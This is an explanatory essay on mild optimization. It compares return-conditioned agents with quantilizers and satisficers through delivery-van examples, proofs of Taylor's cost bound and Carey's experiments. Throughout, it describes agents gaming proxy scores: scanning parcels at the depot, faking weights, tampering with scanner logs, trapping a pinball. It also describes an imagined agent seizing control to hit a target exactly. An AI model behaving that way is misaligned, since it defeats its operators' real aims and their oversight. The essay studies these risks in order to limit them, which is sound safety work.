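# Return Conditioning as Mild Optimization, Compared with Quantilization and Satisficing

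## What it means to ask an agent for a moderate score

Return conditioning trains an artificial agent on records of past behaviour, each labelled with the score it earned, so that an operator can later ask the agent for a chosen score. Operators usually ask for a high score, but they could ask for a moderate one. The hope is that the agent would then do enough for the job without the strange or destructive measures that the last few points could require. If so, return conditioning would be an easy way to achieve mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal with deliberately limited force so that errors in the goal do limited damage. Whether it counts as mild optimization depends on how the agent uses the requested score and how it compares with two other designs, the quantilizer and the satisficer.

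In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn from numerical feedback called reward. For example, an agent that drives a delivery van might receive a reward of one point each time it scans a parcel as delivered. One shift is a run (also called an "episode" or "trajectory"), and the total reward over the shift is the return. A policy is a rule that gives, for every situation the agent may meet, the probability of each action it could take there.

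The delivery company wants parcels to reach customers without its drivers hitting cyclists, but it counts scans because they are easy to count. A measurable score that stands in for the real aim is a proxy. This proxy works well enough for most ways of driving a van, since drivers who scan more parcels have mostly delivered more. It can fail with a maximizer, an agent that looks for whatever earns the highest expected return. Honest driving may earn at most 130 scans a shift, while scanning the whole load in the depot yard takes ten minutes and earns 200. A maximizer that searches thoroughly will find the depot trick and rank it first, though a weak search might never find it.

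*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes the general pattern, in which selecting for a proxy can break its connection to what people care about. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a larger example, an agent told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

Mild optimization rests on the intuition that finding a way to game the score takes more search than finding the behaviour the designer intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this intuition but doubts that acting on it is worthwhile, because optimizing less hard weakens the agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where they were harmless. That objection applies to all the designs below, but return conditioning at least lets the operator adjust how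 hard the agent optimizes after training by changing one number.

### Three designs and one delivery round

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, gave return conditioning one of its first working forms. The name refers to a swap: ordinary methods often predict the return as an output, and here it goes in as an input. The programmer picks a moment in a recorded run, adds up the rewards that followed, counts the steps that remained, and gives a neural network those two numbers together with the situation at that moment. The network learns to predict the action that came next in the record. With few possible situations and plenty of data nobody would need a network, because the answer is a count:

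B(a | s, R, h) = N(s, R, h, a) / N(s, R, h)

Here N(s, R, h) is the number of recorded stretches that start in situation s, last h steps and earn R in total, and N(s, R, h, a) is the number of those that begin with action a. Suppose the van reaches a junction at ten o'clock with 70 points still to earn before the end of the shift. If 40 recorded stretches match, and the driver took the ring road in 30 of them and the high street in 10, the policy takes the ring road with probability three quarters.

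A toy environment in the same paper shows that the same return can come from quite different behaviour. The agent takes an action worth one point when asked for one point in one step, but when asked for one point in two steps, it gains two and then loses one.

*All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that if the programmer leaves out the command, the result is behavioural cloning, which is plain imitation of everything in the records. The behaviour that produced the records is the base distribution, or base policy, and the command picks out a part of it.

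In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues did the same with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They wrote each recorded run as one long sequence that lists, for each step, the return-to-go (the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the run), the situation and the action, in that order. The network learns to predict each action from what precedes it in a window of recent steps (30 in most of the Atari games they tried). The loss measures only how far the predicted actions are from the recorded ones, so training does not reward the network for a high return.

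To use the trained network, the operator enters a target return in place of the first return-to-go. The agent acts, subtracts the reward it receives from that number, and repeats this until the run ends. A courier agent that earns one point per parcel scanned might be given a target of 100. If it has scanned 30 parcels by ten o'clock, its return-to-go is 70, and it drives as past drivers did when they went on to earn 70 more points. If luck with the traffic has let it scan 60 by then, its return-to-go is 40, and it drives like past drivers who went on to earn only 40 more, some because they had an easy afternoon and others because they had a breakdown.

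Asking for a different return does change the score an agent earns. Srivastava and colleagues asked one trained agent for a range of returns in a simulated moon landing, averaged 100 runs for each, and found a correlation of about 0.98 between the requested and achieved returns. Low requests worked less reliably. Training kept only the best runs seen so far, and some agents did not produce very low returns when asked. Chen and colleagues also found that target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they plotted, with an almost perfect match on Pong and two simulated walking tasks. On the Atari game Seaquest, the agent could exceed the best run in its data when they asked for more than that run had earned. All these results are based on average scores, so they don't show how the agent earned them.

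A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while a research fellow at MIRI, limits optimization by choosing partly at random. It takes a base distribution that the operator trusts, ranks the actions in it by expected score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Suppose the base distribution is 1,000 shift plans from human drivers, ten of which use the depot trick, and q is one tenth. All ten probably rank in the top 100, so the quantilizer picks one of them one time in ten, while a maximizer would do so every time. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among the drivers, and Taylor's guarantee about expected cost follows from this limit. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

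Return conditioning closely resembles quantilization. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, notes that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model (a model trained to produce new examples like its data) is a natural way to build a quantilizer. An important difference is that a quantilizer ranks plans by expected score, while a return-conditioned policy selects past runs by the score they happened to get.

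A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If the threshold is 100 expected points, every plan worth 100 or more is acceptable, including the depot trick. The definition doesn't specify which acceptable plan the agent picks. MIRI mentions that a satisficer might therefore build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

Designers who want agents to aim for "enough" have therefore tried to specify more about how an agent chooses among sufficient plans. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximize, replaces the minimum score with an aspiration, which is a constraint that the agent has to meet but has no reason to exceed, such as an expected total between 95 and 105 parcels. The courier agent would use a model of the town to predict which totals it could still reach after each turn, and choose among the suitable turns by separate safety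 criteria. The project names Decision Transformer as the existing design closest to its own, but a Decision Transformer learns its behaviour from data, while a SatisfIA agent plans it.

### Obtaining a return and resembling the runs that obtained it

"Ask the agent for 100 points" has two readings, and the safety case depends on which one is true of the trained policy. On one reading the agent picks whatever action makes a return of exactly 100 most likely. On the other it picks actions with the frequency they had, in the same situation, among past runs that earned 100. Bayes' rule shows how far apart these are:

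P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Under the first reading, the agent takes the action a with the highest P(R | s, a), the probability that a leads to the return R from state s. Under the second, the probability of an action is P(a | s, R), which is proportional to P(R | s, a) multiplied by P(a | s), how often past agents took that action in state s. An action that no past agent took there therefore has probability zero, however likely it is to produce the target return.

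Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recorded drivers are cautious cheats, who sit in the depot and scan exactly 100 parcels to avoid attracting attention. The other 990 drive honestly, and one in ten of them, or 99 drivers, scores exactly 100 by chance. An agent that maximizes the probability of scoring 100 cheats every time, because cheating always produces that score. An agent that imitates the runs that scored 100 cheats about 9% of the time, because 10 of those 109 runs involved cheating. This is about nine times the rate among the recorded drivers, but far below the maximizer's 100%.

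The two readings are easy to confuse, even for specialists. Srivastava and colleagues describe their function as the probability that an action leads to the desired return, which is the first reading, but the formula they print beside this description is the second.

The same confusion came up in the comments under a forum post by Sam Marks (2022), *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. The post argued that agents of this kind have safety advantages, some of which might survive if the agents kept training on their own runs. In the comments, Marks imagined an agent with a memory of 10,000 runs and a command to score in the top 5% of them. It stumbles on a way to hack the reward, and that one run scores far above all the others. A commenter expected the agent to switch to hacking the reward at once. He argued that the network learns a model of its environment, and that one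 example is enough to change the actions the agent chooses using that model. He also thought a modest target wouldn't help, because an agent that had seized complete control could hit the target score exactly, while ordinary play might come in too high or too low. The command would therefore give the agent a reason to seize control.

Marks answered that a network that behaved like this would predict its own data very badly, because 499 of the 500 runs in the top 5% contain no hack. He thought the commenter had in mind a policy that maximizes the probability of getting reward R, whereas the trained policy "tries to behave similarly to past episodes which got reward R". After its discovery, the hack would become slightly more common and then spread gradually through later runs. He hoped this would be slow enough for people to step in.

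Marks is right about what the training aims at. The loss compares predicted actions with recorded ones, so a policy that pursued the target by unrecorded means would score poorly. He also granted that this protection fails once many of the runs that earned the commanded return show bad behaviour. His correction does not fully answer the commenter's further complaint that a network adjusted in small steps keeps no exact count of its past runs, so what it does after an outlier depends on that network.

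Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the agent only imitates runs that obtained the requested score. They compared Decision Transformer with plain cloning of the top-scoring part of the data. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, average scores were nearly equal, at 56.1 for Decision Transformer and 56.7 for cloning the top 10%. On Atari, where they used 1% of the available data, cloning the top 10% did far worse. On Breakout, for example, it scored 28.5 and Decision Transformer scored 267.5. They attribute the difference to the network also learning from runs unlike the ones it is told to match. So "act like past runs that obtained R" describes the ideal policy, and a trained network reaches it partly by generalizing from runs that obtained other scores.

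### The argument for a moderate command

With the imitative reading in place, the case for commanding a moderate score as a safety measure has five premises.

1. The recorded behaviour is acceptably safe. The drivers in the records cheat, speed and hit things no more often than the company can live with.
2. Selecting the runs with a moderate return does not greatly multiply any harmful behaviour. If one recorded shift in 1,000 involved a serious harm, the rate among shifts that scored 100 is of the same order.
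3. An agent that acts step by step in a chancy world reproduces the selected runs. The selection picks out whole shifts, traffic and weather included, but the agent chooses only the driving, and the traffic comes afresh each day.
4. The trained network is close to the exact conditional policy. Most situations never occur twice in the records, so the network has to fill in what the count in the formula above would have been.
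5. A moderate proxy score means that little true value was sacrificed to get it. A hundred scans stand for roughly a hundred parcels in customers' hands, and not for sixty in hands and forty in a hedge.

These premises together imply that the agent is moderate and safe. The first two limit the rate of harm in the runs the agent is meant to copy. If one recorded shift in 1,000 is harmful and selection at most triples the rate, then at most three in 1,000 of the selected shifts are harmful. The premises about step-by-step action and about the network imply that approximately the same limit applies to the agent on the road. The premise about the proxy covers losses too ordinary for anyone to have counted as harm, like the parcels in the hedge.

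## What a quantilizer guarantees, and on what assumptions

The argument for a moderate command assumed that selection multiplies harm by no more than some small number, such as three. The operator of a quantilizer sets that number in advance, and a short proof shows that the agent does not exceed it. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts, dates Taylor's first account of the idea to September 2015. Her paper appeared at a workshop in 2016.

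### The limit and its proof

Taylor's quantilizer picks a plan at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by expected score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out the probabilities. Write D(a) for the probability of plan a under the base distribution, and go down the ranking from the best plan until the plans passed make up a share q of that distribution. The quantilizer then chooses plan a with probability Q(a), which is:

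- D(a)/q for each plan above the cut-off
- whatever probability is left over for the plan at the cut-off
- zero for each plan below it

If several plans tie at the cut-off, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their probability under the base distribution D. With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from D. As q approaches zero, it picks the best plan with nonzero probability under D, which may not be the best possible plan.

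The ratio Q(a)/D(a) is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable a plan is under the new agent than under the base distribution. It never exceeds 1/q. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, meaning the harm that the score does not measure, and assume that it is never negative. Then:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c] / q

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The proof assumes only that the hidden cost c is never negative, so the operator doesn't need to know which plans are harmful. The proof doesn't use the scores either, so a quantilizer that ranks plans badly will achieve less, but the bound still holds.

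Taylor also proved that no agent can get a higher expected score than a quantilizer while respecting this limit for every possible non-negative cost. Suppose an agent chooses some plan twenty times as often as the base distribution does. All of the hidden cost could lie on that plan, and the agent would then incur twenty times the base cost. To stay within 1/q times the base cost in every case, an agent must therefore keep every plan's probability at or below D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap by giving the best plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

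Carey points out that this rules out some natural alternatives. For example, a designer might reward an agent for both its score and its resemblance to the demonstrations, then have it take the action with the highest total. The agent then takes that action every time, however rare it was among the demonstrators. If actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, any exact action has probability zero under the base distribution, so the possible loss is unbounded.

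### A worked case

Suppose the delivery company's drivers follow four kinds of plan. The hidden cost includes everything the scan count leaves out, such as parcels that never reached anyone.

| Plan | Expected scans | Hidden cost | Share among drivers | Share at q = 0.5 | Share at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful round | 90 | £0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary round | 105 | £5 | 40% | 80% | 0% |
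| Hurried round | 120 | £50 | 9% | 18% | 90% |
| Depot trick | 200 | £2,000 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| **Expected scans** | | | 99.8 | 109.6 | 128 |
| **Expected hidden cost** | | | £26.50 | £53 | £245 |

At q = 0.1 the limit is ten times £26.50, or £265, and the agent's expected hidden cost is slightly below it. At q = 0.5 the expected hidden cost equals the limit of £53, because all the costly plans are in the better half of the ranking and each becomes twice as likely. A maximizer would have an expected 200 scans and £2,000 in hidden costs. So would a quantilizer with q = 0.01, because every plan in the top hundredth uses the depot trick. An operator who wants protection from the trick has to keep q well above the share of drivers who use it.

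The theorem does not determine which q the operator should pick, or whether to quantilize at all. If a scan is worth £3 to the company, imitating the drivers' own mix of plans yields about £273 a shift after hidden costs, while q = 0.5 yields £276 and q = 0.1 only £139. If a scan is worth £1, imitation beats both quantilizers. Quantilizing improves on imitation only where fairly common plans score much better than average without costing much more.

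### Hidden costs that are sometimes benefits

The assumption that c is never negative excludes demonstrators who do unmeasured good. Suppose 1% of the drivers' plans lead to a crash that costs £100,000, and another 1% involve stopping at accidents to give first aid, which is worth £100,000 to the people helped. The average hidden cost among the drivers is zero. If the crashes come from fast drivers who scan a lot, and the first-aiders scan very little, a 0.1-quantilizer keeps the crashes and drops the first aid. It then crashes one time in ten, for an expected loss of £10,000, which exceeds the supposed bound of ten times the drivers' average, or zero.

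Carey worked out what remains of the guarantee when the unmeasured part of a plan's value can go either way:

- If hidden benefits never exceed some amount b per plan, the quantilizer still gives the best guarantee, but it is weaker by b(1 − q)/q, which is nine times b when q = 0.1.
- If hidden harm has a known maximum and hidden benefit has none, the best guarantee comes either from maximizing the score or from plain imitation, and no quantilizer in between improves on both.
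- If neither has a limit, only exact imitation guarantees anything. Any other agent takes some action more often than the demonstrators and some other action less often, and the hidden harm could lie in the one and the hidden benefit in the other.

A commenter under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrote that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm from an action has no upper bound. Adam Jermyn, who wrote the post, replied that he doubted there were useful bounds. The proof allows a single action to do any amount of harm, as long as the average harm under the base distribution is finite. But the worry is reasonable, because nobody can estimate the average of a rare and enormous harm from 1,000 records that don't contain it.

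The best reply is to limit quantilizers to narrow tasks. Van drivers probably do little good that a company couldn't add to the score, so one-sided costs are a fair approximation for them. They are not a fair approximation for an agent that can act freely in the world, because almost anything it does could have large side effects, good or bad. MIRI lists a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

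### A base distribution that can stand multiplication

For the guarantee to be useful, the harm rate in the base distribution has to be small compared with q, and the operator has to know that it is. If the drivers cause a disaster in one shift in a million, a limit of 100 times the base rate keeps the risk to at most one shift in 10,000. If they cause one in every hundred shifts, the limit is 100% and rules nothing out.

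It is hard to find a distribution that is both safe and useful. If a robot sends random signals to its motors, it will almost always lie twitching on the floor, so q would have to be extremely small for it to make coffee, and a limit of 1/q would then allow almost anything. Jermyn suggests training a generative model on what people write and prompting it for the plan of a good person who wants to do the task. He admits that the model might then produce the plan of someone who only thinks he is good.

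Drawing the base distribution from human behaviour helps with some familiar worries. In one of MIRI's examples, an AI system told to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. People hardly ever propose this, so a quantilizer rarely picks it, even if it scores highly on the stated goal. The same reasoning partly answers the complaint that a satisficer might build a maximizer. A quantilizer seldom hands the job to a maximizer if doing so is very improbable under the base distribution.

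*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, lists those where the observed reward reached a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. In the simple case, where the agent can stay in any state, its average shortfall in true reward gets close to zero when only a small fraction of states are corrupt. The result depends on uncorrupted high-reward states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones. A random pick from the list will then probably be uncorrupted, while an agent that chose the state with the highest observed reward could easily end up in a corrupt one.

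### Luck in the ranking, and one draw for the whole plan

Ranking recorded runs by the score they happened to earn can favour the wrong plans. Suppose half the drivers take the motorway and always scan 110 parcels, while the other half take back lanes and scan 70 or 130 with equal probability. The best quarter of recorded shifts are all lucky days in the lanes. An agent that copies those shifts will take the lanes every day and average 100, below the drivers' own average of 105. A true quantilizer with q = 0.25 would take the motorway and average 110.

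The limit on hidden cost still holds despite this mistake, at least if the agent picks one plan and sticks to it for the whole shift. A plan's share among the top-scoring runs is D(a) times its chance of landing there, divided by q. Since that chance is at most one, the share is at most D(a)/q. In the example, the lanes became twice as common, which is within the limit of four times. Ranking by luck does lower the operator's score, however. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* suggests handling noisy rewards by revisiting each state until the agent has a tight estimate of the average reward there. That works in a small environment, but not for a courier, who never drives the same shift twice.

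The condition that the agent sticks to one plan matters more. With q = 0.1, the tenfold cap holds for a single draw of a whole plan. If the agent instead draws at each of five junctions from the top tenth of turns, a particular route can become up to 100,000 times as likely, because the five factors of ten multiply. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

For tasks with many steps, Carey treats a complete policy as the "action" and draws it once. This restores the proof, but the agent must then estimate the score of whole policies, which is much harder than comparing two turns at a junction. If each day's harm depends only on that day's driving, the agent can draw a new policy each morning and each day's expected harm will stay within the limit. If harm takes several days to build up, the multiplication returns.

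### Whether quantilization adds anything

A 2021 argument indexed on LessWrong holds that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer with a bounded amount of output. Suppose 1,024 plans are drawn at random from the base distribution and numbered, and a maximizer can output only one of the numbers, which takes ten bits. The best plan on the list will usually be around the top thousandth of the distribution, so this maximizer scores about as well as a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024. The converse also roughly holds. In a suitable code, about one in 1,024 random strings encodes any given plan that takes ten bits to describe, so a quantilizer over random strings with a slightly smaller q will do at least as well as that plan. Reasons to doubt that a narrow output channel makes a powerful AI safe therefore seem to apply to quantilizers too.

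But the equivalence is about scores, and the danger depends on what the ten bits are used to select. If they are used to select one of 1,024 human shift plans, the result is a human shift plan, but if they are used to start an arbitrary short program, the result could be almost anything. The cost limit also applies to a maximizer that chooses from the list of human plans. It can choose a plan only if it is on the list, and the chance that a given plan appears in N random draws is at most N times its base probability. Picking the best of N samples therefore obeys the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The objection is a good argument against quantilizing over random strings, but a weak one against quantilizing over trusted behaviour.

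Jermyn objects that any power a quantilizer gains over its base model makes it less safe. A generative model that imitates good people and answers once is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. If the operator samples many times and keeps the best answer, the answers become more powerful but less typical of the people the operator trusted. The model might imitate an extremely capable biologist on the best day of her life, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Selecting the best of 1,000 samples also takes 1,000 times the computation, for about ten bits of selection. Jermyn thinks training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of that computation.

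Taylor had proposed "targeted-impact" quantilization as a way around part of this, where the agent needs to have a low impact only in some restricted domain. Jermyn wrote that he could not follow the argument, because the resulting algorithm seemed the same as before.

One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, rather than to make generative models safer. He had in mind tasks where the training distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough. He thought the statistical trade-off was fairly unimportant compared with the danger that the training distribution is itself unsafe. He also thought that training a second model on the filtered answers might avoid the extra computation.

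In another reply, a commenter who called the post on online generative modeling his own, presumably Marks, noted that building a quantilizer is trivial if the training data include rewards, because the operator can condition on a reward in the top 5% of those seen so far. He also suggested asking only for pretty good biology and feeding the answers back into the training data, so that the model's standard for "pretty good" gradually rises. Jermyn found this better than asking directly for a superhuman model, but not very comforting, because there could be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous misaligned model.

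Jermyn is right that the guarantee gets weaker as q shrinks, because it only bounds expected harm at 1/q times the base level. Whether the actual danger grows as fast depends on where the harmful plans rank. If the drivers who hit cyclists are mostly bad drivers who also scan few parcels, selecting from the top half makes the agent safer than the average driver. Jermyn's trade-off applies in full only when the harmful plans score high, but an operator who doesn't know whether they do has to plan for the possibility.

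### Carey's experiments

LessWrong's index describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but Carey trained quantilizers on three simulated tasks in 2019. In each task, he gave the agents a proxy score and evaluated them on a different, true score.

- In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley between two hills and should reach the finish as fast as possible. The proxy rewarded it at each step for being far to the right. Carey had 901 runs that the experimenter had played by hand.
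- In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and move forward. The proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle, averaged over the run. Two people recorded roughly 3,800 runs.
- In Video Pinball, an Atari game, the proxy was the score in the game. The true score subtracted a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where a player can keep it bouncing indefinitely for points. Carey took 380 human runs from a public dataset.

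He built a quantilizer by ranking the recorded runs on their proxy scores, keeping the top fraction q of runs, and training a network to imitate them. This is conditioning on a return above a cut-off, and a run's rank depends on luck as well as skill. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the runs and a standard reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy.

All three maximizers gamed the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers got higher true scores than the maximizers on all three tasks. They beat plain imitation only in Hopper, though the paper's abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines". In Hopper the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with a larger q did barely better. In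 Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These comparisons are rough, because the paper shows the scores only in a chart of five training runs per method and is inconsistent about which values of q Carey tested.

The guarantee did not predict where quantilization would help. It applies only to Video Pinball, the one task of the three where the hidden part of the score can only lower the total, and quantilization did not beat imitation there. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, where the guarantee does not apply but leaning forward was correlated with good performance in the human runs.

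That result doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits expected hidden cost but doesn't guarantee that selection will beat imitation. Carey also names two errors that the theorem leaves out: the agent has only a sample of the base distribution, and the network only approximates the quantilizer. Selection quickly shrinks the sample. The top tenth of 380 pinball runs is 38 runs, which is very little data for learning a game from screen images.

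## Conditioning on an exact return or on a threshold

The operator of a quantilizer picks q, which fixes the most that any behaviour can gain. An operator who commands a return picks a number of points, and the recorded runs then determine how much each behaviour gains. The second premise of the argument for a moderate command is that harmful behaviour gains little. The operator can test this premise using only the recorded runs, before any agent acts on them. The limit derived here can still fail if the agent does not reproduce the selected runs.

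### How much selection can multiply a behaviour

Let E be the set of runs that the operator selects, for example all shifts that earned exactly 100 points, or all that earned at least 100. Let x be anything a run either contains or doesn't, such as the depot trick. Bayes' rule gives the share of x among the selected runs:

P(x | E) = P(x) × P(E | x) / P(E)

Selection therefore multiplies the share of x by P(E | x)/P(E), the rate at which runs with x land in E divided by the rate for all runs. If 20% of all shifts earn 100 points but 40% of shifts with speeding do, speeding is twice as common among the selected shifts as among all shifts. A behaviour becomes rarer if runs with it land in E less often than average.

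The probability P(E | x) is at most 1, so the multiplier is at most 1/P(E). The quantilizer's bound on hidden cost therefore also holds for the selected runs, with P(E) in place of q.

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derived the same ratio for single actions. For an action a in situation s, the ratio is P(R | s, a)/P(R | s), as in the earlier formula for a policy that imitates past runs.

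Selection changes little when behaviours hardly differ in how often they reach the commanded return, so the multiplier can be far below the limit. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example in which the recorded agent chose two options equally often, and one succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Half of all runs succeed, so the limit is 2, but selecting the successes multiplies the options' probabilities by just 0.99 and 1.01.

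### When a threshold gives a quantilizer

Suppose the operator selects every run whose return is at least θ, and let q = P(R ≥ θ). Each selected run becomes 1/q times as common as before, and the rest are dropped. This is exactly a quantilizer whose options are whole recorded runs, ranked by the returns they earned.

Taylor's quantilizer instead ranks plans by expected score and multiplies the probability of every plan above the cut-off by 1/q. A threshold on earned returns multiplies each plan's probability by its chance of clearing the threshold, divided by q. The two methods agree if each plan earns the same return every time it is run. Otherwise luck affects which plans the threshold favours, as it did with the motorway and the back lanes. Carey proved his results for policies ranked by expected score, but his experiments ranked runs by earned score.

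This limit applies to runs only if q is a fraction of runs. Chen and colleagues cloned the top 10% of time steps in their data, ranked by the return of the run each step belonged to. If high-scoring runs last twice as long as average, those steps come from only 5% of the runs, and a behaviour could become 20 times as common among runs instead of 10.

Conditioning on an exact return selects only the recorded runs that earned that return, instead of a top fraction. It excludes runs that earned less and runs that earned more, including those from any exploit that always overshoots the target. The limit is still 1/P(E), but P(E) is now the share of runs that earned exactly that return.

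### Four strategies and two commands

In an invented delivery fleet, a shift earns 0, 5 or 10 points. Drivers follow one of four strategies, only one of which, the exploit, is harmful. The quantilizer in the last column uses q = 0.13 because 13% of all shifts earn 10 points.

| Strategy | Returns | Base share | Exactly 5 | At least 5 | Exactly 10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
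| Careful | 5 (90%) or 0 (10%) | 80% | 96.6% | 82.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Skilled | 10 (80%) or 5 (20%) | 10% | 2.7% | 11.4% | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| Gamble | 10 or 0, evenly | 9% | 0% | 5.1% | 34.6% | 15.4% |
| Exploit | 10 or 5, evenly | 1% | 0.67% | 1.14% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| **Limit on any multiplier** | | | 1.34 | 1.14 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Commanding a return of exactly 5 lowers the exploit's share from 1% to 0.67%. Half of the exploit's shifts earn 5, compared with 74.5% of all shifts, so its share is multiplied by 0.5/0.745. Commanding exactly 10 raises its share to 3.8%, because half of its shifts earn 10, compared with only 13% of all shifts. Commanding at least 5 raises its share to 1.14%, which is as much as the limit allows, because the exploit never earns less than 5.

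In this fleet the moderate command is safer only because the exploit misses the moderate return more often than the other drivers do. If the exploit earned exactly 5 every time, commanding 5 would raise its share to 1.3%, while commanding 10 would eliminate it.

Ranking by expected score doesn't make the selection safer here. The exploit averages 7.5 points, second only to the skilled strategy's 9, so the quantilizer gives it the full multiplier of 7.7. Commanding 10 gives the exploit half that multiplier, because only half of its shifts earn 10. But the quantilizer's mix of strategies would score better on new shifts, with drivers averaging 8.3 points, compared with 7.6 for the mix from shifts that earned 10.

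Russo describes how to select on expected score using only recorded runs. The programmer rescales returns to between 0 and 1, labels each run a success with probability equal to its return, and selects the successes. This multiplies each strategy's frequency by its average return divided by the average over all runs. In the invented fleet, the exploit's frequency rises only to 1.5%, and no run can become more than twice as common. The average score also rises only slightly, from 5.0 points to 5.4.

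A threshold can raise the score by much more, but it can also lower it. Russo gives an example with 100 options. Ninety-nine of them usually pay close to 0 or close to 1, averaging 0.5, and the other reliably pays about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds substantially beat the labelling method, but very high ones do worse than random choice because they favour the options that sometimes pay almost 1.

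### Rare targets and narrow bands

A command for a middling return can have a much looser limit than a command for the highest return. Suppose 60% of shifts earn 2 points, 39.9% earn 10, and 0.1% earn 6. This could happen if drivers get a large bonus for finishing the round and almost nobody gets only part of it. The limit is 1/0.399, or about 2.5, for a command of 10, and 1/0.001, or 1,000, for a command of 6.

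Whether that thousandfold increase occurs depends on how the drivers earned 6 points. If they all altered the scanner's log halfway through the shift, commanding 6 selects only tampering. If their scanners ran out of battery, the command is harmless but not useful. An operator can't rule out tampering without inspecting those few runs.

Thresholds avoid this surprise because raising one can only shrink the selected set and loosen the limit. "At least 6", for example, covers 40% of shifts and has a limit of 2.5. With exact returns, a higher target can be more or less common than a lower one, so the operator can't infer the limit from the height of the target.

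Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the probability of the commanded return its "return coverage", and their bounds on a return-conditioned agent's performance also get worse in proportion to one over this probability. In their example, a deterministic task with 20 steps, each return above 10 occurs in at most one recorded run in ten billion, because a run must repeat an unlikely choice many times to earn that much. One over the coverage is then at least ten billion, which makes the limit too large to give any protection.

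If returns vary continuously, each exact return has probability zero, so the limit 1/P(E) is infinite. The operator can instead command a band, such as 95 to 105. The limit then depends on the band's width, and halving a narrow band roughly doubles the limit. The operator can also keep the exact command and compare probability densities, which measure how concentrated returns are around a value. The multiplier becomes p(r | x)/p(r), the density of the commanded return r among runs with x divided by its density among all runs. This ratio has no general upper limit.

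An exact command favours behaviour that controls the score precisely. Suppose a company scores delivery shifts by the total weight delivered. Honest totals follow a bell curve centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 10. In one shift in a hundred, the driver fakes the weights, and these totals follow a bell curve with the same centre but a standard deviation of only 0.1. At exactly 100, the density of faked totals is 100 times that of honest ones, so about half of the selected shifts involve faking. A band from 95 to 105 includes nearly all the faked shifts but also 38% of the honest ones, so faking makes up only 2.6% of the selected shifts.

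This supports part of the worry, raised in the comments under Marks's post, that an agent with complete control could hit a modest target exactly. If some recorded runs already involve tight control of the score, conditioning on an exact return increases their probability by a larger factor than conditioning on a wide band would. A trained network probably treats nearby returns similarly and so behaves as if the command were a band whose width nobody chose.

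### Fixed rewards, percentiles and exponential weights

Marks's post listed three ways to condition an agent on reward:

- The operator picks a reward that would be good enough, such as 100, and keeps it there while the agent's behaviour changes. Marks thought this looked a lot like a satisficer.
- The operator picks a percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th, and raises the target as those rewards rise. Marks called this a quantilizer and was most excited about it.
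- The agent favours runs in proportion to the exponential of their reward. Marks thought this felt much more like an optimizer, and he was more nervous about its safety.

The percentile option, as he worded it, conditions on the reward at the 95th percentile. This selects only the runs that earned exactly that reward, so it is not quite a quantilizer. With 1,000 recorded shifts, that reward is roughly the score of the fiftieth-best shift, and if two shifts share it, the limit is 500. Conditioning on the top 5% selects 50 shifts, so the limit is 20. Marks used this top-5% version in his comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, and it is a quantilizer over runs.

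Conditioning on an exact return has one advantage over using a threshold, which is that it can exclude reward hacking that earns a higher return. In Marks's thought experiment, the 500 runs in the top 5% include the single reward-hacking run, but a command for the reward at the 95th percentile excludes it.

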